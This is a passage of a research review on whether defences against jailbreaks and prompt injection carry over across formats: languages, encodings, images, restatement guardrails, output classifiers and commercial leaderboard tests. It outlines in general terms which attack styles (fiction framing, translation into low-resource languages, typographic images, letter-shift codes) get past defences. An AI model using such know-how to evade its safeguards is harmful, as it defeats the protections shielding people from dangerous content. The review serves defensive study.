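Training on commands protected Laya against nearly all of the new planted sentences. It also lowered the success of label attacks by 17.9 points, almost as much as the 19.2 points from training on labels themselves. None of the training significantly reduced accuracy on clean text, which would have been the equivalent of over-refusal.

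The much smaller benefit for Unicode variants, 2.2 points, does not clearly show a failure of transfer, because even training on altered characters lowered their success by only 3.7 points, and that of its own kind of attack by 5.8. Laya lost more right answers the more tokens an alteration added, which suggests that it could no longer read the text properly, a problem that training it to ignore instructions would not fix. The difference between 2.2 and 3.7 is also uncertain, because Khan and P trained each copy only once, and two runs of an earlier version differed by 1.1 points on average.

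Good average results can also hide weaknesses. Against a model trained on all four kinds of attack, a typical planted string succeeded about 5% of the time. But an attacker who could try 34 held-out strings on each text and keep the best one succeeded on 58% of texts.

### New attacks in readable English

Protection carried over better in *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful requests. Its method adjusts attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small controller, which learns to strengthen or weaken 20% of the heads by a factor of up to five while the model reads a prompt.

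The controller needed only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. In one version, the harmful examples were all plain requests. In another, they were split equally among plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and requests with a string of text that software had optimised to prevent refusal. The table gives averages for five open models and nine types of harmful prompt.

| | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on three types |
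|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts rejected | 71.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary requests answered | 99.1% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words refused | 8.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

On the eight types other than plain requests, which this controller had not seen in training, the rejection rate rose from about 69% to 96%. Including jailbreaks in the training data therefore added almost nothing. The undefended models already refused about 90% of plain requests, and Obidov and colleagues trained the controller on the models' own style of refusal, so it probably strengthened an ability the models already had.

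Models given standard fine-tuning on the same 30 examples from three types also rejected about 96% of the harmful prompts, but they answered only 25% of ordinary requests. Testing on harmful prompts alone would have made the two methods look equally good.

All nine types leave the request readable in English. Six add an optimised string to it, one puts it inside a prompt written by a person, one rewords it, and one changes nothing. The results show that models can be made to keep refusing plain requests when these are reworded or surrounded by distracting text. The tests did not cover codes, Welsh or images. The harmless test prompts also had no strings or jailbreak text around them, so it is unclear whether the models would have answered harmless requests in the same formats.

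Attackers also do better when they can adapt to the defence. Obidov and colleagues ran two attacks directly against models with the controller and found a rejection rate of 85%, compared with 59% for undefended models facing attacks tuned to them.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a defence on jailbreaks that another model had invented. The attacking model rewrote harmful requests without seeing any examples of jailbreaks. Each rewrite's score was the product of two numbers, one for getting a detailed answer and one for keeping the original intent, so a rewrite that did badly on either scored low. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the rewrites that had worked.

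They tested it on five other kinds of attack, and the average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2%. But the results differ between the four attacks that reword the request in English or put it in a new setting and the fifth, which translates it into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

| | Refusals before → after | Average StrongREJECT score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Four attacks in English | 23% → 46% | 0.58 → 0.32 |
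| Translation | 73% → 73% | 0.07 → 0.10 |

Refusals doubled for the English attacks. For translation, the average did not change, because refusals rose from 54% to 69% on one test set and fell from 92% to 77% on the other. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the fall to a slight weakening of safety in other languages, but the rise on the other test set makes a general weakening doubtful.

The study shows that varied training examples help. When the researchers used the same method but replaced the invented rewrites with prompts from one known attack, the average score fell by only 28.6%. The model became much safer against that attack but improved less against the others.

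The training also reduced the model's helpfulness unevenly. The model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe requests that contain alarming words or themes. It answered 8% of harmless requests set in games or fiction. It correctly refused 99% of the unsafe requests in the same test, so its harm gap was about 43 points. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

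Many jailbreaks use fiction, and the attacking model arrived at it on its own. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that the defence reacts to how a request is presented, not to what the user intends. That explains why the defence worked against several English attacks, why it refused harmless stories, and perhaps why it had no effect on translated requests that involved no story.

### From text to images

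Training on text can protect a model against harmful requests that include images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used unlearning, a method that aims to make harmful answers less likely and refusals of the same requests more likely, while keeping answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. They changed only the part of the model that processes language.

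The experiments compared unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning, and text with images. The table shows how often attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded. An attack counts as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. The varied training set combines images and text in many ways.

| Training | Text requests | Harm split between text and image | Varied image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 91.0% | 66.4% |
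| Unlearning with text | 3.6% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| Unlearning with typographic images | 31.6% | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Fine-tuning on typographic images | 43.3% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Fine-tuning on varied image attacks | 24.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Training on text alone protected against image attacks better than training on typographic images did, even with the same unlearning method. Fine-tuning on typographic images hardly changed the success rate of the attack that splits the harm between text and image, but fine-tuning on varied image attacks reduced it almost to zero. The choice of training images therefore mattered more than whether the training data included images at all.

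Searching for refusal phrases overstates the number of harmful answers, but the main result also holds when Llama Guard classifies the answers. By that measure, unlearning with text lowered the success of the split attack from 75.7% to 7.5%. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that text training works because the model turns every input into a form its language part can process. The model has to produce a harmful answer as text whatever the format of the request, and unlearning makes that answer less likely.

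Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the test with LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, three models that combine images and text in different ways. After text unlearning, fewer than 5% of attacks with typographic images succeeded against any of them. But those images all came from one collection with a single style. The researchers then made 90 new typographic images in 11 styles, which recovered up to 58–69% of the behaviour that unlearning had suppressed.

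This range may overstate the danger. Balaji and colleagues also mention a success rate of 19.2% for typographic attacks, and they found elsewhere that searching for refusal phrases counted many broken replies as successes. The new styles included role play and other languages, so they changed more than the appearance of the words. Still, the result is a reason not to treat success against one set of images as proof of protection against images in general.

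### From images to text

Balaji and colleagues then reversed the experiment by unlearning with images and testing on 72 typed prompts about the same harmful subjects. In all three models, fewer than 1% of image attacks still succeeded. About 3% of the typed prompts succeeded against InstructBLIP, but 40.3% succeeded against LLaVA and more than 30% against IDEFICS.

These figures again come from a search for refusal phrases. Llama Guard classified 13.9% of LLaVA's replies (10 of 72) as harmful, 9.7% of IDEFICS's and 2.8% of InstructBLIP's. The models are in the same order as in the phrase search, but the gaps are smaller. Some of the typed prompts are academic or industrial questions that a safe model could reasonably answer, which also makes the higher figures hard to interpret. Some of IDEFICS's safety may have come from general damage to the model, since its accuracy on ordinary questions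 about pictures fell from 24% to 12%.

Balaji and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how closely each model joins images to text. InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 tokens before passing it to its language model, so training on images may affect the same narrow connection whatever the images show. LLaVA uses a simple converter that keeps the two formats more separate. This explanation is a plausible guess, since there are only three models and they differ in other ways too.

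They also tried to improve the transfer by training only the parts of each model that most influenced its handling of the other format. After unlearning with images, the share of typed prompts that drew a harmful reply from LLaVA fell from 13.9% to 1.4%, according to Llama Guard. The share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, because many replies were broken text rather than refusals. The method needs a small set of examples in the other format to choose which parts to train, so that format is no longer completely held out.

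### Does protection follow surface form?

Khan and P conclude from their results that "what transfers is the surface form", which in their study is a sentence that names one of the options. A more general hypothesis is that training on one format also protects a model in other formats that look similar. The next table compares this general hypothesis with the results of all the studies that tested something absent from training.

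| Trained on | Tested on | Similar surface? | Did protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | Other planted sentences | Yes | Almost completely |
| Planted commands | Unicode variants | No | Very little |
| Some unfinished prompts | Other unfinished prompts | Yes | Mostly not |
| Unfinished prompts | Complete questions | Partly | Yes |
| Plain requests | Requests with added text or rewording | Partly | Almost completely |
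| Invented English rewrites | Other English attacks | Yes | Partly |
| Invented English rewrites | Translations | No | No |
| Text | Images | No | Mostly, but less for new styles |
| Typographic images | Attacks split between text and image | Partly | From hardly at all to about half |
| Images | Text | No | Depended on the model |

The hypothesis fits the results for the planted sentences and the invented rewrites well. It doesn't fit the finding that safety training carried over from text to images, which look nothing alike, or that it failed to carry over between different kinds of unfinished prompt, which look very similar. Surface similarity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety training to carry over.

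The past-tense results also count against the idea that safety training carries over best to prompts with similar wording. A past-tense question shares most of its words with the direct question, while a translation may share none. Yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier research in which preference training generalised to other languages, and their own tests found large differences in refusals between tenses. Unlike translation, changing the tense may also change what the user seems to want, so a difference in meaning could explain part of the result.

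A better explanation may be that protection carries over when training changes something the model uses in both formats. Unlearning makes a harmful answer less likely, and the answer is text whether the request was text or an image. The controller trained on plain requests probably strengthened refusals the model could already produce. In both cases, the change affects a step after the model has read the request. This agrees with evidence from model internals that several languages share a refusal direction, and that some neurons involved in refusing text also help models refuse harmful pictures.

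If training instead teaches the model to detect a feature of the input, it should protect only against jailbreaks with that feature. A model that has learned to detect fiction will refuse other jailbreaks that use stories, but not a harmful request made directly in Zulu. On this account, how much surface form matters depends heavily on the kind of training. The account also predicts that the model will refuse harmless requests that share the feature.

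This explanation came after the results, and none of the studies tested it. The studies also differ in models, training methods and measures of success, so the table cannot separate the effects of these differences. A fair test would use two copies of the same model and the same requests for both. It would train one copy to recognise a feature and the other to refuse plain requests more reliably, then measure the harm gap of each in formats missing from training.

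### Adding formats one at a time

A developer who finds a gap in one format can usually add examples in that format to the training data. The past-tense experiment shows that this can work quickly and protect against new requests in the same format. The later stages of Tülu 3's training also suggest that a model can improve on an unusual encoding and on plain text together, although those stages did not isolate the effect of any format.

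Adding a format to safety training works less well when the model cannot read the format, as with Laya and altered characters. Adding a format can also make the model refuse harmless requests in it. If every Welsh example in training is harmful, refusing everything in Welsh is the easiest rule for the model to learn, so the training data should include harmless Welsh requests too.

The number of possible formats is a bigger problem. Suppose a model can handle ten languages, five ways of encoding text, three ways of dividing a request into messages and four image layouts, with the plain version included in each count. That makes 10 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 600 combinations. A developer who starts with plain English and changes one thing at a time would cover only 19 of them: the plain version, nine other languages, four encodings, two ways of dividing the request and three image layouts.

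Training on those 19 formats might protect the other 581, but only if protection against single changes still works when those changes are combined. None of these training studies tested that systematically. Each new ability multiplies the total, so a sixth encoding would add 120 combinations but only one new single change.

Training on varied examples can reduce the problem without covering every case. Invented rewrites worked better than prompts from one known attack, and varied image attacks worked better than one typographic set. But a developer who trains on every known format has none left to test whether the training generalises. Keeping some formats out of training gives up a little protection but makes that test possible.

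## Evidence from defences that restate the request or check the answer

If a model refuses harmful requests most reliably in plain English, a developer may not need to train it on every format. Software could instead restate each request in plain English and check whether the model refuses that version.

### The Structure Rewriting Guardrail

Broomfield and colleagues built a defence of this kind, which they call the Structure Rewriting Guardrail. Suppose a user types "Explain how to do what these images describe" and uploads four pictures whose words together read "bake bread without yeast". The guardrail takes four steps:

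1. It sends the text and images to a model, with an instruction to restate the request in plain English without answering it. The model writes "Explain how to bake bread without yeast."
2. It sends that sentence to the answering model, which replies with a recipe.
3. It checks whether the reply is a refusal. This one is not.
4. It discards the recipe, sends the original text and images to the answering model, and gives the user the new answer.

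If the request were harmful and the model refused it in step 2, the guardrail would pass on the refusal and stop there.

Answering the original in step 4 keeps details that the restatement may have dropped, such as a request for a reply in Welsh. It also gives the model a second chance to refuse. But if the restatement loses the harmful part of a request, the model will answer the harmless version in step 2, and the guardrail will then pass on the harmful original. The procedure therefore guarantees a safe response to the original only when the model refuses the restatement, although Broomfield and colleagues write that any safe response to the restatement guarantees one.

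### The test on GPT-4o

Broomfield and colleagues used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o both to restate requests and to answer them. They tested the two formats that had worked best against it: words spread over several coloured images, and the colour code in several images. For harmless requests, they used the 180 prompts they had already written in those formats. For comparison, they tested NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit, which used GPT-4o to check whether each input broke a written policy.

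| System | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Approximate harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% | 43 points |
| NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% | 51 points |
| Restatement check alone | 14% | 6% | 80 points |
| Full rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% | 77 points |

NeMo and the rewriting guardrail stopped about the same share of harmful requests, but NeMo refused far more harmless ones. The NeMo policy required the model to block garbled language, and a harmless request in a colour code could easily look garbled.

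The third row counts a request as blocked only if GPT-4o refused the restated version, regardless of how it would have responded to the original. In the full guardrail, a harmful request has to get past GPT-4o twice. If the two steps failed independently, 14% of 44%, or about 6%, would succeed, which matches the rate the researchers found. The same calculation for harmless requests gives 1 − (0.94 × 0.87), or 18% refused, close to the actual 17%. Most of the unnecessary refusals therefore seem to come from GPT-4o's response to the original images. When the researchers read the replies behind the 6%, they found that most were errors by the refusal check.

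The guardrail can only add refusals, so it cannot help when the model refuses a harmless request because of its format. A system that returned the answer to the restated request could help, but the restatement might leave out details.

The test covered one model and two image formats, and didn't include conversations, Welsh or Tamil. In the 44% figure, a request counts as successful if any of three runs succeeded, so the comparison is fair only if the guarded systems also had three runs.

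Guardrails that read the original format can have the same weakness as the models they protect. Broomfield and colleagues gave NeMo the coded requests from their conversation tests, this time with GPT-4 as the judge. NeMo blocked every request spread over several messages but let through 51.8% of those in a single message. It also blocked 96.1% of harmless coded conversations. A simpler judge, also based on GPT-4, blocked every harmful conversation and only 2.1% of the harmless ones, but it let through 14.1% of the single messages. One flagged message was enough to block a whole conversation, so both judges had more chances to block a conversation than a single message.

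### What the guardrail shows about the cause

The comparison of image formats did not show whether GPT-4o had read the images at all. The guardrail results indicate that it read most of them, because GPT-4o wrote the restatements itself and then refused 86% of the harmful ones. It refused at most 6% of the harmless restatements, so it was not refusing everything. GPT-4o could therefore usually read these requests and refuse them in plain English, yet it answered 44% of them in their original format, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

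However, restating a request changes more than its format. The image prompts included instructions about how to answer, which a restatement of only the core intent leaves out. Some of the improvement may come from removing them, which would suggest that competing objectives were also a cause. To separate this effect from that of format, researchers could restate only the words in the images and keep the instructions.

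The result also doesn't show whether GPT-4o failed to recognise the harm in the images or recognised it and still didn't refuse. Restating the request in plain English would fix either problem, because the model can both recognise and refuse harmful requests in that form. A developer who only wants to stop harmful answers can therefore use the defence without knowing which step failed.

### What restating depends on

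The model that restates a request must understand the request's format at least as well as the model that answers it. Broomfield and colleagues recommend this, and using GPT-4o for both jobs was a simple way to achieve it. If a company used a smaller model for restating to save money, that model might turn a request it couldn't read into something vague and harmless, and the larger model would then read the original and answer it.

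Restating a request also has to preserve its meaning, and machine translation can lose some of it. In the 2026 study *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, using human translators instead of Google Translate raised the success rates of harmful conversations by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. The study translated out of English, but a guardrail that translates into English could lose harmful meaning in the same way. According to the study, translating answers back into English for its judge may also have distorted them.

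A restatement can also make a request more harmful. If a model restated a history student's question about how people did something in the past as a request for instructions, the guardrail could refuse it. *MrGuard* (2025), a safety classifier for several languages, has a scale for rating translations that could also measure restatement errors in both directions. Native speakers give a translation 0 if it changes whether the text is safe, 1 if it keeps the safety label but alters the meaning, and 2 if it keeps both.

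An attacker who knows about the guardrail could try to mislead the restating model. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests another defence that transforms prompts, but only against attackers who don't know that a defence exists. It claims no robustness against attackers who know the defence's exact rule. Broomfield and colleagues likewise tested the guardrail with prompts they had written to attack GPT-4o without one.

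Finally, restating takes more compute, because the guardrail needs three calls to the model plus a check for refusal, instead of the usual one call. Harmless requests take the most, because the guardrail skips the last call when the model refuses in step 2.

### Decoding with ordinary software

Undoing some formats doesn't require a language model. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a decoding step in front of Llama Guard. The step detects a common computer encoding, a letter-shift code and Zulu, and turns each into English. They tested it on 1,879 harmful requests, each presented with ten kinds of attack, three of which used these formats.

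Decoding alone raised the share of attacks that Llama Guard caught from 57.7% to 76.2%. If decoding made no difference to the other seven kinds of attack, it must have raised the share caught in the three formats by an average of about 62 percentage points (18.5 / 0.3). Yang and colleagues report results by format only for their full system, which also fine-tunes Llama Guard.

| Format | Caught by Llama Guard | Caught with decoding and fine-tuning |
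|---|---|---|
| Computer encoding | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Letter-shift code | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

The average gain in the table is 73 points, so decoding alone could account for most of that gain. But fine-tuning without decoding did even better over all ten attacks, catching 92.3%, and adding decoding raised this only to 94.1%.

The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence that the classifier understood the requests. Yang and colleagues trained it on 940 examples of the same ten attacks, all harmful, so it could have learned to flag anything encoded. Going by its published scores, the full system flagged about 1% of the 2,000 harmless test prompts, but these were ordinary instructions in plain English, with none in code or Zulu. Decoding carries less of this risk, because Llama Guard then judges the content.

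Decoding also added little time, raising the median per request from 333 to 371 milliseconds, but someone has to program each format in advance. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) also decodes the computer encoding, because its classifier otherwise treats encoded requests as similar to harmless ones. A language model that restates requests is slower but can handle a format that nobody anticipated.

### A defence that starts only when there is an image

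Defences for images usually turn the picture into words. ECSO (2024) has the model describe an image and then checks the request again as text. TAIJI (2025) extracts the text from an image and highlights the key phrases.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* that such a defence can miss requests in a format it was not built for. They presented 100 harmful requests as computer code or formal logic, with and without an unrelated image. The table gives success rates for the code version against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

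| | Text only | Text with an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83% | 84% |
| ECSO | 83% | 10% |

ECSO had no effect on encoded requests sent as text alone, but stopped most of the same requests once any image was attached. A blank image worked almost as well as one with a caption, so the defence wasn't finding harmful content in the picture. Zhang, Guan and colleagues suggest that the image triggers a safety check that ECSO otherwise skips. They couldn't inspect the commercial systems, but the effect also appeared in three open models they ran on their own server, where it ranged from 7 to 46 points.

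This suggests that a second check can catch encoded requests that the model would otherwise answer, if the check runs. Attaching an image to every request would be a poor way to make it run, because the image raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on harmless requests from 11% to 78%, whether or not ECSO was on.

The researchers therefore used another model to detect encoded text and attached the image only when it found any. The detector flagged nearly all the requests written as code but only 12% to 16% of those in formal logic. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 10% for code but only from 49% to 42% for logic. Refusals of harmless requests returned to 11%. However, those requests were all in plain English, so the detector rarely attached an image to them, and the model might refuse harmless requests in formal logic more often.

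The same study tested SAGE, a defence for text prompts, on requests written in set theory. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SAGE lowered the success rate from 54% to 4% when the request was text. Little of this effect carried over when the same text was in an image, where the rate was 34% without SAGE and 33% with it.

### Checking the answer

Checking the output avoids much of this difficulty. If someone asks for a bread recipe in a picture, in code or over five messages, the answer is usually still a recipe in plain English, so a classifier that checks only the answer doesn't need to process the picture or the code.

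*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) combines this idea with restating the request. One model answers the original request, and a second model guesses what request could have led to that answer. The guessed request is then given to the first model, and if it refuses, the user gets a refusal. The guess should be free of any misleading wording in the original, because it is based on the first model's answer rather than the attacker's text. The defence can therefore restate a request written in a format that is new to the second model.

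A simpler approach is to classify the answer directly. Azulay and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried this on answers to requests in their visual encoding. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged most harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. The researchers attribute its misses partly to its small size and partly to errors in their own labels.

The test was easier than it sounds. The attack prompts included an instruction to write out the decoded request before answering, so many of the answers probably contained the harmful request in plain English. The researchers also tested the classifier on only one of their four kinds of attack. They compared harmful answers only with refusals, which are easy to tell apart from them, and not with helpful answers to harmless requests on similar topics. The result supports the idea that an output check can work across input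 formats, but it doesn't show how many ordinary answers the classifier would block.

An output check can catch harmful answers, but it shows little about why the model gave them. Like the rewriting guardrail, it cannot restore answers that the model wrongly refused to give.

### When the answer is encoded too

An output check loses its main advantage if the user asks for the reply in a code or another language, because the classifier has to read that format. Models can produce such answers. In tests by Broomfield and colleagues, about a third of the coded requests that asked for a reply in a letter code succeeded. No study here measured how well classifiers detect harmful answers in that code, but Llama Guard detected only 4.8% of requests in a letter-shift code, which suggests they may do poorly.

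Other languages may be less of a problem than codes, since Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages. But a classifier that covers a language may not classify text in it as accurately as English text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the training data for such classifiers relies heavily on machine translations of English examples, and that independent tests still find guardrails weak on harmful text in other languages.

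Blocking every answer that the classifier can't read would stop encoded harmful answers, but it would also stop a bread recipe in an unsupported language. The alternative is to decode or translate the answer before checking it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which sorts defences by stage, describes output guards as reading the request and the answer together. This could help with a code the user invented, because the request may explain how to read it. The guard would still need to be as good at following that explanation as the model that wrote the answer.

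## Evidence from repeated training runs and deployed systems

Developers usually release a model from only one training run, and most of the evidence so far comes from such models. When Llama 3.1 refused nearly every request written in look-alike letters and Qwen2.5 did not, the cause could have been the pretraining data, the safety training or chance. Training is partly random, because a model starts from random numbers and reads its data in a random order. If a second run with the same data and method produced different weaknesses, testing one model would reveal little about the effects of the data or the method.

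### Training the same model again

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues reported a test of this with 150 small models. They started from a public collection built with 25 "data recipes", which are different ways of choosing and filtering pretraining text. For each recipe, the collection has three models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining seed, the number that fixes the random starting values and the order of the data. The researchers gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, changing only the post-training seed, which sets the order of the training examples.

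Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, for a total of about 9.6 million answers across all models. Of these prompts, 2,000 came from the WildJailbreak dataset. The other 1,212 came from HarmBench and combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. The WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If a model refused 5 of its 20 answers to a prompt, its non-refusal rate for that prompt was 0.75.

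The researchers then calculated the correlation between two models' rates across all the prompts. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation measures whether the same prompts work relatively well on both models, so it can be high even if prompts work far more often on one model than on the other.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the halves with each other. If *h* is that correlation, the reliability of all 20 answers is ρ = 2*h* / (1 + *h*). The corrected correlation between models *a* and *b* is

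*r* / √(ρ*ₐ*ρ*ᵦ*),

where *r* is the uncorrected one. If the halves correlate at 0.88, for instance, the reliability is about 0.936, which is typical of these models. Models with the same recipe and different pretraining seeds had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.759, and 0.759 / 0.936 gives 0.811. The correction has the same purpose as the repeat baseline for matched pairs.

### Which jailbreaks work

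The table compares pairs of models that differ in only the post-training seed, in the pretraining seed, or in the data recipe as well.

| | New post-training seed | New pretraining seed | New data recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Same, after removing the average effects of template and request | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on one model and also do on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
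| Leads of 10–20 points between two templates that reverse | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Repeating pretraining with a new seed changed which jailbreaks worked much more than reordering the safety examples did. Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference, although the researchers had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the seed. The effects ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

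The correlation of 0.811 is high partly because some templates are strong against almost any model and some requests are easy for almost any model to refuse. The second row covers the HarmBench prompts with those average effects removed, which leaves only how well a particular template works with a particular request. The separate pretraining runs were much less similar in this respect.

Most of the differences were still a matter of degree. Only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on another with the same recipe. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on the other. An attacker could therefore reuse many jailbreaks, but a developer could not rely on their exact ranking to stay the same. The most successful of the 91 templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with a new post-training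 seed, but in only 27% of pairs with a new pretraining seed.

Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed can still produce a model with noticeably different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with the same starting values, data order and code. The processors produced slightly different numbers, and the weights already differed slightly after one step. After safety training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, only a little above the 0.814 for different seeds with the same recipe.

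Comparisons between formats might be more stable than these comparisons between templates. Each template's success rate came from only 5 to 24 prompts, whereas a comparison of formats can use hundreds of requests, which partly averages out the quirks of individual prompts. But the size of the format gap could also vary between training runs, and this study had no matched pairs to measure that variation. A ten-point gap in one finished model is therefore weak evidence about its developer's data or method.

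### How often jailbreaks work

The pretraining data mattered more to how often the models failed. Chang and colleagues estimate that the data recipe accounts for 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates (95% confidence interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. With a different judge, the recipe's share was 23% and the pretraining run's was 49%.

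Even comparing averages requires more than one model per recipe. An estimate of a recipe's average rate from a single model had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between the recipes' averages. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points.

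WildGuard also overestimated how often the models failed to refuse. It put the average rate at 53%, but human labels on a sample lowered the estimate to 28%. This error does not explain the main finding, because models from the same pretraining run also agreed more closely when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the classifier's labels.

### Replacing the safety data

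All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples, so their similarities could depend on those examples. To test this, Chang and colleagues replaced 110,800 safety examples in the fine-tuning data with the same number from other public datasets, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same. They then retrained models from three pretraining runs of one recipe and compared them with the originals.

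The removed examples included about 50,000 from WildJailbreak's training set. The researchers had taken 2,000 of their test prompts from WildJailbreak's separate evaluation set, so those prompts resembled some of the removed examples. The table gives the corrected correlations for the two sources of test prompts.

| Models compared | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, same safety data | 0.987 | 0.983 |
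| Different runs, same safety data | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same run, different safety data | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, different safety data | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data mattered slightly less than changing the pretraining run on the HarmBench prompts, but far more on the WildJailbreak prompts. Safety examples seem to strongly influence which similar prompts a model refuses, and to have less influence on other prompts. This would match the results of some of the experiments that left a format out of training.

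Although the prompts that worked had changed, the new models failed less often overall, which the researchers had not expected. The average non-refusal rate across all the jailbreak prompts fell from 49% to 25%, according to WildGuard. The replacement data protected the models well, even though it contained no examples from WildJailbreak. The lower rate alone doesn't show whether the models became better at recognising harm or more cautious in general. If they did become more cautious, they didn't learn it from refusals of harmless requests, because the new data contained none, while the old data contained about 10,000.

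The evidence for local coverage is also tentative because the researchers decided to separate the two sources after seeing the overall result. It rests on one set of replacement data and three pretraining runs. A later stage of training, which they left unchanged, still contained some of the removed prompts.

The study's largest models have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots. Agreement was also closer within a pretraining run than between runs for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but the study can't show whether this holds for frontier models. Testing larger models would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Their tests used only text, so they don't show whether weaknesses in reading images vary in the same way.

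### The AI Security Leaderboard

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can test it as customers use it, with the developer's guardrails switched on. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of this kind using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak technique counts as "universal" if it gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

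The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The table shows how many were universal in at least one domain and, for comparison, how many plain requests received a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert search |
|---|---|---|---|
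| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |

Nearly half of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test with plain requests would have found no real difference between the two models. When the researchers asked the models to classify all 360 plain requests, Gemini labelled or blocked every one as harmful, so an inability to recognise those requests as harmful does not explain its failures.

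Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They put the cost for the other two models at more than $14,000, if one exists. These figures are more useful for ranking models than as prices. For cyberattacks with Grok, the launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, while a table in the full report gives $206.

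The count of zero for two models covers only the techniques the researchers tried. They did not include attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they expected to work better against the strongest defences. The count would also have left out a technique that succeeded on 70% of the requests in a domain.

The automatic judge's errors make the 75% threshold harder to reach. In a sample checked by people, the judge missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates applied equally to every technique, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues implies that a technique would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a technique that always worked would score only about 67%. The error rates must differ between techniques, because the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks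 in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the leaderboard probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, especially in biology.

### How protection varies between topics

Protection differed between domains as well as between models. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models, but it found some in every other domain for both Gemini and Grok. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the number stayed similar or rose in the other four domains.

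The guardrails around the models may be part of the reason. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of plain biological requests before the model could reply, but no more than 3% in any other domain. Grok's service blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and less than 9% elsewhere. Claude's service blocked every plain request in all five domains, so its results on those requests are little evidence of what Claude's safety training would have achieved alone.

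GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked at most 3% of plain chemical requests, yet the researchers found no universal chemical jailbreak for it, so blocking plain requests does not explain every result. The model's own refusals, a check on its answers or a stronger reaction to the jailbreaks themselves could explain why they found none. A test of the whole system can't distinguish these possibilities.

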